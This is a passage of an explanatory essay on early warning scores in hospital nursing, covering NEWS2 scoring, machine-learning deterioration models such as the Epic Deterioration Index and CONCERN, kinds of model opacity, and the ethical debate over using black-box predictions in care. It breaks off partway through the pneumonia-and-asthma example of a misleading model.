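# Opaque Predictive Models for Early Intervention in Nursing Care

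## How nurses use predictions to act early

An early warning score is a number, computed from a patient's data, that is used to rank hospital patients by their risk of deterioration. Deterioration here means a worsening that leads to death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care unless someone acts. A nurse can calculate the simplest scores by adding up points on paper. Newer scores come from prediction models that learn from the records of past patients. Some of these models are opaque, meaning that their users cannot learn or follow how the model turns a patient's data into a score. Hospitals use both kinds of score to bring a nurse, and then a doctor or a critical care team, to the bedside sooner.

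### Who notices first, and what delay costs

Nurses are on the ward day and night, taking vital signs and seeing patients between measurements. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes a ward nurse worry and found 37 signs. Many are physical, such as noisy breathing or clammy skin. Others are hard to chart, such as a change in behaviour, a look in the eyes, or a conviction that something is wrong. Nurses could become worried before any change in the vital signs. *When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of the same intuition, links it partly to a patient departing from the expected course of recovery.

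Nurses' worry about a patient already prompts many emergency calls. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,634 calls to the rapid response team at a large private hospital in Brazil. Wards can call this team of critical care staff when a patient is getting worse. Worry alone prompted 27% of the calls, and worry together with abnormal vital signs prompted another 39%. Six hours before the call, the average score on a simple vital-signs scale was low in every group. Patients whose nurse called on worry alone went to intensive care less often (40%) than those whose vital signs alone prompted the call (50%). This may be because the nurses called earlier or because those patients were less ill, and past records can't show which.

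The argument for acting quickly relies on studies of delay. *Association Between Intensive Care Unit Transfer Delay and Hospital Mortality* (Churpek, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2016) used a statistical score called eCART to identify when ward patients became critically ill, then measured how long they took to reach intensive care. Of 3,789 patients in five hospitals, 46% waited more than six hours. Of those, 33.2% died in hospital, compared with 24.5% of patients who moved sooner, and each extra hour was associated with 3% higher odds of death. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,068 emergency team calls and found the same 3% increase for each hour between the first abnormal vital signs and the call. Over six hours, this compounds to about 19% higher odds. If delay caused the whole increase, waiting six hours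 would raise a patient's risk of dying from 24.5% to about 28%.

But nobody assigned these patients to wait, so the link between delay and death may be confounded. Those who waited in the Churpek study were slightly older and had worse kidney function, though the 3% figure held after adjustment for age, vital signs and laboratory results. Confounding can also make delay look less harmful than it is, because staff respond faster to the sickest patients. In *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients*, which covered patients who had deteriorated on a ward, 72% of those who died had a repeat set of vital signs within an hour, against 43% of the survivors. The records make it likely that delay causes harm, but they don't establish how much.

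### A NEWS2 score, worked through

The standard points score in British hospitals comes from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). It is the second version of a chart that the college launched in 2012 so that staff across the National Health Service would share one system. The nurse measures six vital signs, gives each 0 to 3 points according to its distance from the normal range, and adds 2 points if the patient needs oxygen. Here is one patient, scored on the official chart:

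| Measurement | Patient's value | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95 | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Room air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 95 a minute | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

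None of these readings is alarming alone, but together they score 6, which is above the threshold of 5 for an urgent response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) says the registered nurse must immediately tell the medical team and ask for an urgent assessment by clinicians competent in acute illness. The patient needs to be somewhere with monitoring facilities and have their vital signs checked at least every hour. A score of 7 triggers an emergency response, with continuous monitoring and a team that has critical care skills. This patient's score would rise to 8 if they needed oxygen to keep their saturation at 94%, or to 9 if they became newly confused.

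The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, in anyone who scores 5 or more and shows signs of infection. The College cites an audit of 2,003 patients with sepsis in British emergency departments, in which 11.3% of those with a first score of 5 or 6 died within 30 days, compared with 5.5% of those with a first score of 0 to 4.

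Every step is open to inspection. The nurse can see that breathing contributed 2 of the 6 points and tell the doctor. A committee set the weights by adjusting earlier scores according to clinical opinion. The college treats the total as an aid to judgement, so a nurse who is more worried than the score warrants must still escalate to a senior colleague.

### From the chart to treatment

A score of 6 helps the patient only if it leads to effective treatment, which takes seven steps. Someone must chart the vital signs, and a person or computer must calculate the score and compare it with the alert threshold, the score at which the system notifies staff. The alert must reach a nurse, who must assess the patient and escalate, and the staff who respond must give a treatment that works. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than half of the patients who needed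 treatment would get it through this route. If any step fails completely, the score has no benefit, however accurate it is.

Charting is the first weak point. The college's minimum for a patient who scores 0 is one set of vital signs every 12 hours, so even software that recalculates every minute can be using data that is almost 12 hours old. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies, lists missing vital signs among the factors that make deterioration harder to recognize.

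Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025), in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, reviewed 264 such transfers at a Norwegian hospital. In the 24 hours before the move, 62% of the patients had reached a NEWS of 5, and 46% had reached 7. Internal bleeding, disturbed heart rhythm and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) were more common among patients who stayed below 5, while sepsis and respiratory failure were more common among those who reached it. A lower threshold finds more patients but also produces more alerts. Of all adult ward admissions, 18% reached 5 at some point and 9% reached 7.

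At the bedside, the nurse checks that the readings are right, looks for a cause and compares the patient's condition with the day before. The comparison matters because a high score has often been high for days. Among the Norwegian patients with earlier scores on file, 53% showed no rise over the previous two days.

Escalation seems to be the step most often missed. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of an acute respiratory unit in an English hospital trust, reports that 93.5% of scores of 5 or more did not lead directly to a medical escalation. That figure counts scores rather than patients, and someone already under treatment may repeatedly score 5 or more, so it does not measure neglect. In the same unit, a single extreme value tended to bring help more readily than several mildly abnormal ones, which is more worrying for the patient in the table.

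Some of the reasons nurses hesitate to call for help are social. One is the fear of raising a false alarm, which gives *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of nurses' experiences of calling rapid response teams, its title. A score can help nurses make their case. According to *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?*, a literature review, nurses use changes in vital signs to "package" deterioration for doctors. A total score of 6 with an agreed response attached gives them something they can report as it stands. Nurses can also get help for patients by using their judgement. On the respiratory unit, about 15% of the patients whom staff escalated had scored under 5.

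The last step is treatment. In a Portuguese study that *Emergency critical care* summarises, emergency teams on the wards most often gave fluids (40.6%), ventilated the patient with a bag and mask (37.3%) or put in an intravenous line (29.8%). An earlier alert helps only if treatment works better when given earlier and there are staff and beds to provide it.

### How a machine-learning model differs

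NEWS2 scores each vital sign separately. A pulse of 95 adds one point whether the patient is 25 or 85, and regardless of the other readings. A machine-learning model learns its own weights from past records. Its developers collect records of many thousands of hospital stays, mark whether each patient deteriorated within, say, 24 hours, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model can also learn interactions, where the meaning of one value depends on another. For example, Churpek and colleagues note that older people have a lower maximum heart rate, so the same fast pulse may indicate more severe illness in them. A model that uses both age and pulse can learn this from the data without anyone writing the rule.

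Many of these models are gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the respiratory rate is above 21, whether the patient is over 75, or whether the blood pressure has fallen since yesterday. Each path through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the predicted risk. One small tree predicts poorly, so the algorithm builds many in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

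Suppose it begins by giving everyone a risk of 5%. A patient who did deteriorate then has an error of 0.95, and one who did not has an error of −0.05. The next tree looks for questions that separate the large positive errors from the rest, and the algorithm adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running score. It recomputes the errors and fits another tree, often hundreds of times. In symbols,

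F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

where x is the patient's data, F_m is the running score after m trees, h_m is the newest tree and ν is a small step such as 0.1. At the end the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^{−F}) turns the score into a probability. The word "gradient" refers to the direction in which a small change of the predictions reduces their misfit fastest; for this kind of prediction, that direction is given by the errors themselves.

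*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a later version of the score that Churpek and colleagues used. The model adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Its 97 inputs include vital signs, blood tests, trends, the time of day and entries that nurses make, such as the Braden scale for the risk of pressure injuries. Nobody at the bedside can follow that calculation, which is one of several ways a model can be opaque.

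Learning from data does not guarantee a better score. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, tried boosted trees on their own records at an English hospital trust, got worse results than with NEWS2, and turned to a different statistical method. Where a learned model does predict better, it improves only the score, and the nurse still has to assess the patient and decide whether to call for help.

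### What else nurses predict

Nurses should respond to sepsis and triage predictions as urgently as they do to predictions of deterioration on the ward. After a sepsis alert, the nurse should look for a source of infection and get a doctor to order blood tests and, if sepsis still seems likely, antibiotics. In the emergency department, nurses should move patients with a high score on arrival up the queue. *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)* (Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) tested NEWS2 there as a way to find patients who need time-critical treatment.

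Nurses can start most of the prevention for falls, pressure injuries and delirium themselves. A patient at high risk of falling should get help walking to the toilet and a review of sedating drugs. A patient at high risk of pressure injury, which is skin damage from lying too long in one position, should get skin checks, more frequent turning and a better mattress. For delirium, an acute state of confusion, the nurse can treat pain, protect sleep and keep the patient's glasses and hearing aids within reach, while the team looks for an infection or a drug that might bring it on. These predictions are useful only if they change what someone does. On a ward that already turns every patient every two hours, a pressure injury score may change very little.

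### Four measures of performance

**Sensitivity** is the share of deteriorating patients that the model flags. At the Norwegian hospital, a NEWS threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of 62% for unplanned transfers to intensive care.

**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate. Joshi and colleagues reported a value of 16% for NEWS2 scores of 7 or more, so about five in six of those alerts were false.

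A score's positive predictive value depends heavily on how common deterioration is. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, 4.6% of 362,926 hospital stays included a death on the ward or a transfer from ward to intensive care. At that rate, 46 of every 1,000 stays would include a deterioration. If a hypothetical score flagged 180 of those 1,000 stays, 29 of them correctly, its sensitivity would be 63% and its positive predictive value 16%. At a hospital where only 23 stays in 1,000 include a deterioration, the same score, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, would have a positive predictive value of about 9%.

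**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who does not. With an AUROC of 0.80, the model ranks 80 of 100 such pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50 right. The measure covers all thresholds, so it does not show how many alerts a ward should expect at its chosen threshold.

**Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk of deterioration, about 20 of them should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would not change its ranking of patients or its AUROC, but a ward that sent a nurse to everyone above 10% would then be sending nurses to some patients whose real risk was just over 5%.

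## What makes a prediction model opaque

A hospital can calculate all four of these measures from a model's scores and a record of what happened to the patients, without knowing the model's formula. Opacity concerns the formula, and people call a model opaque for four different reasons: the formula is secret, it is too complex to follow, the user lacks the training to follow it, or its steps give no clinical reason for the result. Each problem has its own remedy. For example, obtaining the source code of a model with hundreds of decision trees would address secrecy, but it would not help nurses understand the scores.

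### Four kinds of opacity and their remedies

In the simplest case, a prediction model is opaque because its developer keeps the formula secret. The hospital that pays for the score doesn't know how much weight it gives a fast pulse relative to low blood pressure. The developer could remedy this without publishing the formula, by disclosing it to a regulator or, under a confidentiality agreement, to a hospital's statisticians.

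Disclosing a model's formula does little to make its predictions understandable when the formula is too complex. Anyone can download an open-source model, and a computer can easily trace one patient through hundreds of decision trees, but the output would be a long list of yes-or-no answers that nobody could weigh up at the bedside. In such cases the hospital needs a simpler model, which may be less accurate.

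Sometimes a model's formula is public and fairly simple, but the reader lacks the training to interpret it. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a published model gave respiratory rate a coefficient of 0.1 per breath per minute. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute instead of 16 would have 0.6 added to the total, which multiplies the odds of deterioration by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A statistician can work this out from the formula, but a nurse who has never worked with odds would need to learn how, which could take only an afternoon.

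Finally, someone may follow every step and still find no clinical reason for the result. NEWS2 adds 2 points when a patient is on oxygen because needing oxygen is a sign of illness, so taking the patient off it would lower the score but could harm them. To learn which factors change the outcome, researchers need causal studies, such as trials that alter only one factor. Even then, the nurse and doctor must find out why a particular patient needs oxygen. A missing clinical reason is opacity only in a loose sense, since it also affects scores that anyone can add up.

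### What opacity is not

Whether a model is opaque does not determine whether it is accurate. NEWS2 is transparent, but most of the high scores that Joshi and colleagues studied were false alarms. Researchers can also test a model whose formula is secret, because they do not need its coefficients to compare its scores with patient outcomes. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary early warning score built into Epic's electronic health record. The study compared more than 5 million of the index's scores with what happened to 13,737 patients in eight Midwestern hospitals.

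Secrecy does limit who can run such a test, because someone who has patient records but no Epic software can't calculate the scores. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* that incomplete information about the formula is one reason independent validation is difficult.

A completely transparent formula still leaves uncertainty about an individual patient. A nurse can explain every point of a NEWS2 score of 6 and still not know whether this patient will deteriorate. More information about the patient, rather than the formula, reduces that uncertainty.

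A model can be opaque even if it comes with a measure of its certainty. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helps Swedish ambulance dispatchers decide which of several waiting patients gets the next ambulance. The display marks the highest-risk patient in red if the model's confidence is high and in orange if it is low, but no dispatcher could trace the calculation behind either colour.

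A model can also be opaque because users don't know what data it was trained on. This is a separate problem from not knowing its coefficients, since a developer could publish either without the other. Singh and colleagues report that the Epic index was trained on data from three healthcare organizations between 2012 and 2016, so the model predates COVID-19. Byrd and colleagues add that the data left out labour and delivery patients, and that detailed demographics are not public.

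That gap made one of their results hard to interpret. The index's sensitivity was 36% lower for American Indian or Alaska Native patients than for White patients. Only 33 hospital stays among American Indian or Alaska Native patients involved a deterioration, so chance may explain some of the difference. The model may also have learned from too few such patients, or the hospitals may have moved White patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill patients from other groups, which would make the predictions look worse for those groups. The coefficients alone could not show which explanation was right. Knowing who was in the training data would at least help to judge whether it included too few American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

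### Four tools compared

The CONCERN early warning system predicts patient deterioration from the pattern of nurses' charting.

| Tool | Is the formula secret? | Is it too complex to follow? | What must a user learn to follow it? | What reason does it offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | No | No | How to read a points chart | Which vital signs are abnormal |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Yes | Probably not | Some statistics, if Epic published the formula | Contributing factors |
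| CONCERN | Yes | Yes | Training would not be enough | Signs that a nurse is worried |
| Swedish dispatch model | No | Yes | Training would not be enough | Words and answers from the call |

None of the four gives a diagnosis. NEWS2 comes closest to full transparency, and one benefit is that anyone can see from its chart what it leaves out. Joshi and colleagues point out that it includes neither frailty nor laboratory results.

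The Epic index takes longer to classify, because Epic has disclosed different things to different people. Byrd and colleagues identify it as an ordinal logistic regression, a version of the method above for outcomes that come in an order of severity. Epic trained it to predict an escalation of care within 12 hours (a move to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response or resuscitation team) or death within 38 hours. It produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In the standard form of such a model,

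P(outcome at least as severe as j) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(b·x − c_j)})

where x is the patient's data, b is the list of coefficients and c_j is a cut-off for each level of severity, here escalation and death. Epic has not made the values of b and c public.

The inputs are better known. Singh and colleagues name 17: age, five vital signs, seven blood tests, and four items that nurses record, namely the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness), a neurological assessment, the heart rhythm and the need for oxygen. Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), a tip sheet for the hospital's doctors, gives the number as 16. The difference may be due to the version or how the inputs were counted. The tip sheet also directs doctors to a report that shows each patient's score and the factors contributing to it, so staff can see part of how the score was produced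 without the formula.

Epic describes its models to customers in documents called "model briefs". Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, checked the briefs for 12 widely used Epic models, including the Deterioration Index, against 15 sets of reporting guidelines. All 12 described the training data in some way, defined the outcome, explained the intended use and gave an AUROC. Only one gave coefficients or a comparable account of what drove the predictions, and none included a calibration plot or enough detail for someone else to rebuild the model. After the researchers released a preprint, Epic added confidence intervals and explained how it fills in missing data, so outside pressure can produce some disclosure.

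The public still can't read the brief. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that the page for the Deterioration Index required institutional access in December 2025. Lu and colleagues did not reprint the passages behind their judgements, out of respect for Epic's copyright.

The index is therefore opaque mainly because Epic keeps its details secret. If Epic published the coefficients and explained how it prepares each input, a statistician could probably recompute any patient's score in a spreadsheet. Singh and colleagues argue that such disclosure would allow fuller validation and let others refine the model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have intellectual property to protect. That is a weaker reason to refuse confidential disclosure to a hospital than to refuse publication.

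CONCERN would be harder to make transparent. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from gradient-boosted trees. Staff see a green, yellow or red icon, which they can double-click to see details of the prediction. The developers describe the algorithm in a supplement but treat it as intellectual property and will not share it. Sharing it would end the secrecy but would not make the model less complex.

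The factors on CONCERN's screen are an unusual kind of clinical reason. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take more observations and write more notes than the rules require, and the model detects that pattern. A doctor who sees these factors learns that a nurse has been worried, which is a good reason to visit the patient. They don't tell the doctor what is wrong, and nobody would expect less charting to make the patient recover. Rossetti and colleagues also note that people outside nursing often do not understand this kind of data well. A doctor may therefore be puzzled by a screen that makes sense to a nurse, but could learn to read it by asking.

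Spangler and colleagues released the source code for the Swedish dispatch model under an open licence, but its 2,367 predictors still make it opaque. Of these, 1,432 represent words and pairs of words in the dispatch notes, and 861 represent particular answers to the standard questions. The other 74 cover the type of call, the patient's age and gender, the location and the time. The model uses boosted trees, which are hard to follow, to predict four outcomes, including an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew and a journey to hospital with lights and sirens. It then combines the predictions with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a step anyone can follow.

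The researchers also published each predictor's "gain", which measures how much that predictor improved the model's fit to the training data. A high gain shows that a word matters across thousands of calls, but not why one caller ranked above another on a given night, or whether the word describes a dangerous symptom or just reflects the habits of the person typing.

An investigator reconstructing a past decision would need the trained version of the model in use at the time, as well as the open code. The same code produces different decision trees when it is trained on newer records, and the researchers retrained the model twice during their trial.

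### Opaque to whom

A model can be opaque to a nurse and clear to the person who built it, so anyone who calls a model opaque should say which user they mean. They should also say what decision that user has to make, because few decisions require knowing the whole formula.

A ward nurse has a few minutes to decide whether to call for help, and can use those minutes better knowing which values raised the score, whether any of them is a charting error, and what the score means. Singh and colleagues found that the Epic index uses only the latest value of each input, so one new reading can change the score a lot. A nurse who knows this will check the newest reading first when the score jumps, and doesn't need to know the model's coefficients to do so.

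The meaning of the number is harder to convey. In a group of Michigan patients with COVID-19, 74% of those who ever reached a score of 68.8 later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died, during their stay. In the Minnesota hospitals that Byrd and colleagues studied, only 10% of scores of 68.3 or more were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. Both figures can be right because the Michigan researchers counted patients over a whole stay, in a group where 26% had a bad outcome, while the Minnesota researchers counted individual scores on ordinary wards. A nurse who reads 68 as a 68% risk would be wrong in either place. Staff need figures from their own hospital, stated for a fixed period, and teaching in how to respond. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes such teaching as part of one hospital group's introduction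 of the index. The teaching can help staff use a score, but it doesn't make the formula clearer.

A hospital's analysts decide whether to switch the model on and where to set the alert threshold. They need exact definitions of the inputs and the outcome, because a blood test that reaches the model in the wrong units can distort every score. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025) lists tools that let hospitals check a model on their own data, compare its performance between groups of patients and detect changes in its inputs. Analysts can use these tools to discover that a secret model performs badly, but they may not be able to tell why.

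Sometimes a list of inputs is enough to reveal a weakness that an analyst can act on without seeing the model's coefficients. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) discusses another Epic model, which predicts death within a year. Epic warns customers in the brief that the model may be less suitable for cancer patients because it does not use cancer stage.

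Regulators decide for many hospitals at once, so they need evidence from many sites, and they can inspect a formula in confidence. US regulators have instead required disclosure to users. Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certified record software, has required developers to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes these as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data, performance and maintenance plans. The summary does not mention coefficients. The rule gave users information about training data and accuracy but let developers keep their formulas secret.

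Even this requirement is about to end. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new rule eliminates these "model cards". Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication on 28 October 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Developers may continue to supply the information, but hospitals that want to be sure of getting it will have to require it in their contracts.

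Patients may not know that a score exists. Ethics boards waived consent for the trial of CONCERN and for the Minnesota study. A patient who does know might ask whether the score affected their care, who made the decision and how to get a second opinion, but the answers would not be in the formula.

A list of a model's inputs does not show whether it discriminates. *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters* (2021), a commentary on the Michigan study, notes that the Epic index uses age but not race or sex. However, Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have found bias against Black patients in other proprietary models that also excluded race. A patient worried about discrimination needs to know how often the model misses deterioration in people like them, but when Byrd and colleagues did their study, Epic did not report performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

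## The argument that proven results can replace understanding

Much of what nurses, analysts and patients need to know about a prediction model concerns its results rather than its formula. Some ethicists go further and argue that good results are enough: if a tool helps patients, a hospital may use it even though nobody there understands how it works. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Good evidence that a clinical tool does patients more good than harm justifies using it.
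2. Researchers can get this evidence without knowing how the tool produces its output.
3. No transparent tool does as well.
4. Hospitals can control the risks that remain.

The conclusion is that a hospital may use an opaque tool. Premise 3 matters because a hospital that could get the same results from a transparent tool would have no reason to accept an opaque one. Premise 4 matters because the evidence describes groups of past patients, and things can still go wrong for the next patient. The argument covers only tested tools. Researchers can get evidence of benefit, but they may not have it for the score used on a particular ward.

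Ethicists disagree about whether to require explanations from medical AI. In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, Prince and Savulescu (2025) cite a systematic review that found 27 papers against the requirement and 17 in favour.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The best-known defence compares opaque models with drugs. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report in their reply to London, *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), that other writers add penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy.

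Doctors could trust these treatments because a trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. Researchers give the drug to patients chosen at random, so the two groups are alike in other respects, and a large enough difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the drug. They can test a prediction model in the same way, by showing its score to staff on randomly chosen wards, hiding it on the others, and comparing death rates.

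A convincing theory can do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue made recurrence less likely. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well.

London also argues that preferring simple models can harm patients. Suppose that 46 of every 1,000 hospital stays include a deterioration, and that an opaque score catches 70% of them while a transparent one catches 63% with the same number of alerts. The opaque score finds about three more patients per 1,000 stays. If a hospital chooses the transparent score and cannot name a benefit that makes up for missing those three patients, its preference is what London calls "a lethal prejudice".

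The comparison with drugs supports limits on how hospitals use a model, as well as permission to use it. Regulators license a drug for stated uses and doses, and list the people who should not take it. A hospital that treats a model like a drug should therefore test a score in the emergency department before using it there, even if the score has already been tested on surgical wards.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

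In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor may believe an output nobody can trace if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. For example, staff may trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses if it reliably gets doses right. Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check the program against known answers and real data, and test whether its results are artefacts of how they built it. Users can review its past successes and failures, and experts can judge its output.

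Proponents of this argument don't think that opening up the model would settle whether staff should trust it. If a second program displays the reasons behind the first program's output, staff need grounds for believing the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to relying on explanations from a second program. It doesn't apply to NEWS2, because the nurse adds up the points and there is no second program to trust.

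Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma present reliability as sufficient for trust without transparency, but call transparency necessary in one passage. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reaffirm that trust doesn't require opening the algorithm.

Whether a high NEWS2 score is "right most of the time" depends on what a nurse takes it to mean. One who took every high score to mean "this patient will deteriorate" would usually be wrong, as the false alarms in the study by Joshi and colleagues show. But the score can still give a reliable estimate of risk. If 16 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate, month after month, the nurse has good grounds to believe that about one in six such patients will. That risk is reason enough to check on the patient, but not to start a treatment with serious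 side effects.

Durán and Jongsma agree that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what to do. They imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics can harm a baby who was never going to become infected. More evidence about the algorithm's reliability would not resolve their disagreement.

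Wynn (2025) applies the argument to nursing in *The ethics of non-explainable artificial intelligence*, published in the *British Journal of Nursing*. Wynn suggests that an opaque tool may be acceptable where existing methods work poorly, as with pressure injuries. In an invented example, a nurse called Sarah works in a long-term care home with an opaque tool that has proved highly reliable. The tool flags a resident who seems stable. Sarah turns the resident more often and adds skin checks, and a few days later she finds early signs of skin breakdown in time to stop it getting worse.

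The example shows how a nurse might act sensibly on an unexplained score, but its good outcome gives no further reason to trust the tool. If one resident in ten developed early skin damage, a tool that flagged residents at random would also be right one time in ten. The reasons to trust the tool are that Wynn assumes at the start that it is reliable, and that a false alarm would have led only to some extra turning and a few skin checks.

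### Whether good results are all that a hospital owes

The first premise is that evidence of benefit is enough to justify using a model. One objection is that a hospital also owes nurses and patients reasons. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither the patient nor the doctor can tell whether it does. The patient may then consent to a treatment that reflects somebody else's values.

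Durán and Jongsma reply that the trouble in such cases comes from offering the patient only one option. The algorithm could rank several treatments, and the doctor could discuss the risks and side effects of each, which requires understanding the treatments but not the algorithm. Prince and Savulescu add that a doctor can check a recommendation against medical knowledge, and the patient can then weigh it against their own priorities. This check works only if the doctor has enough independent evidence to judge the recommendation.

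An early warning score does not recommend treatment, but it too contains value judgements. Defining deterioration as death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care means deciding not to count a night of untreated pain. The people who set the alert threshold also decide how many false alarms to accept in order to find one more deteriorating patient. A hospital can state and debate both decisions openly without knowing the model's formula.

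Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between explaining a judgement, which means saying how someone reached it, and justifying it, which means showing that it is a good one. When a nurse wakes a patient at three in the morning because of an alert, the patient mostly needs a justification. The nurse can honestly say that a computer flagged the patient as at higher risk and that a check will take two minutes. The nurse can then base any further step, such as calling a doctor, on what the check shows.

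Reasons matter much more when a patient is denied something because of a low score. If a hospital refuses someone a monitored bed because of their score and nobody examines them, the score is the only justification, and the patient can't dispute it without knowing what it left out. Prince and Savulescu hold that accuracy and reliability are necessary for using an opaque tool but probably not sufficient, since much depends on how serious the decision is and how much people are involved in it. Their view seems a better version of the first premise.

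### The asthma patients who looked safe

The second premise, that researchers can get good evidence without understanding the tool, depends on the kind of evidence they collect. A project from the mid-1990s showed that a model can pass every accuracy test and still be dangerous to use.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass a patient's data through layers of weighted sums that nobody can read. On one set of records, the networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

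The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A model that rated these patients as low risk might have recommended sending them home.

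An accuracy test could not have caught the problem, because the patients in the test records had received the same care. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care and 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the records. The test measures

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05

while the decision depends on

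P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20.

If hospitals sent 1,000 asthma patients home on the model's advice, there would be 150 extra deaths. If a doctor corrected the model's risk estimate to 20%, the correction would count as an error in the accuracy test. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal the problem if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. Running it on live patients while hiding the output from staff would not reveal it either, because the patients' care would not change.

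A person who knew some medicine was able to catch the error by reading the rule and asking why it was there. That rule came from a different model trained on the same kind of data. Nobody inspected the neural network, but the researchers reasoned that it must have learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without those patients, but decided against using it because they could not tell what else needed correcting. It might also have learned, for the same reason, that pregnant women were at low risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the project, notes that the team held the network back even though it was accurate on test data.

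Their worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable kind of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

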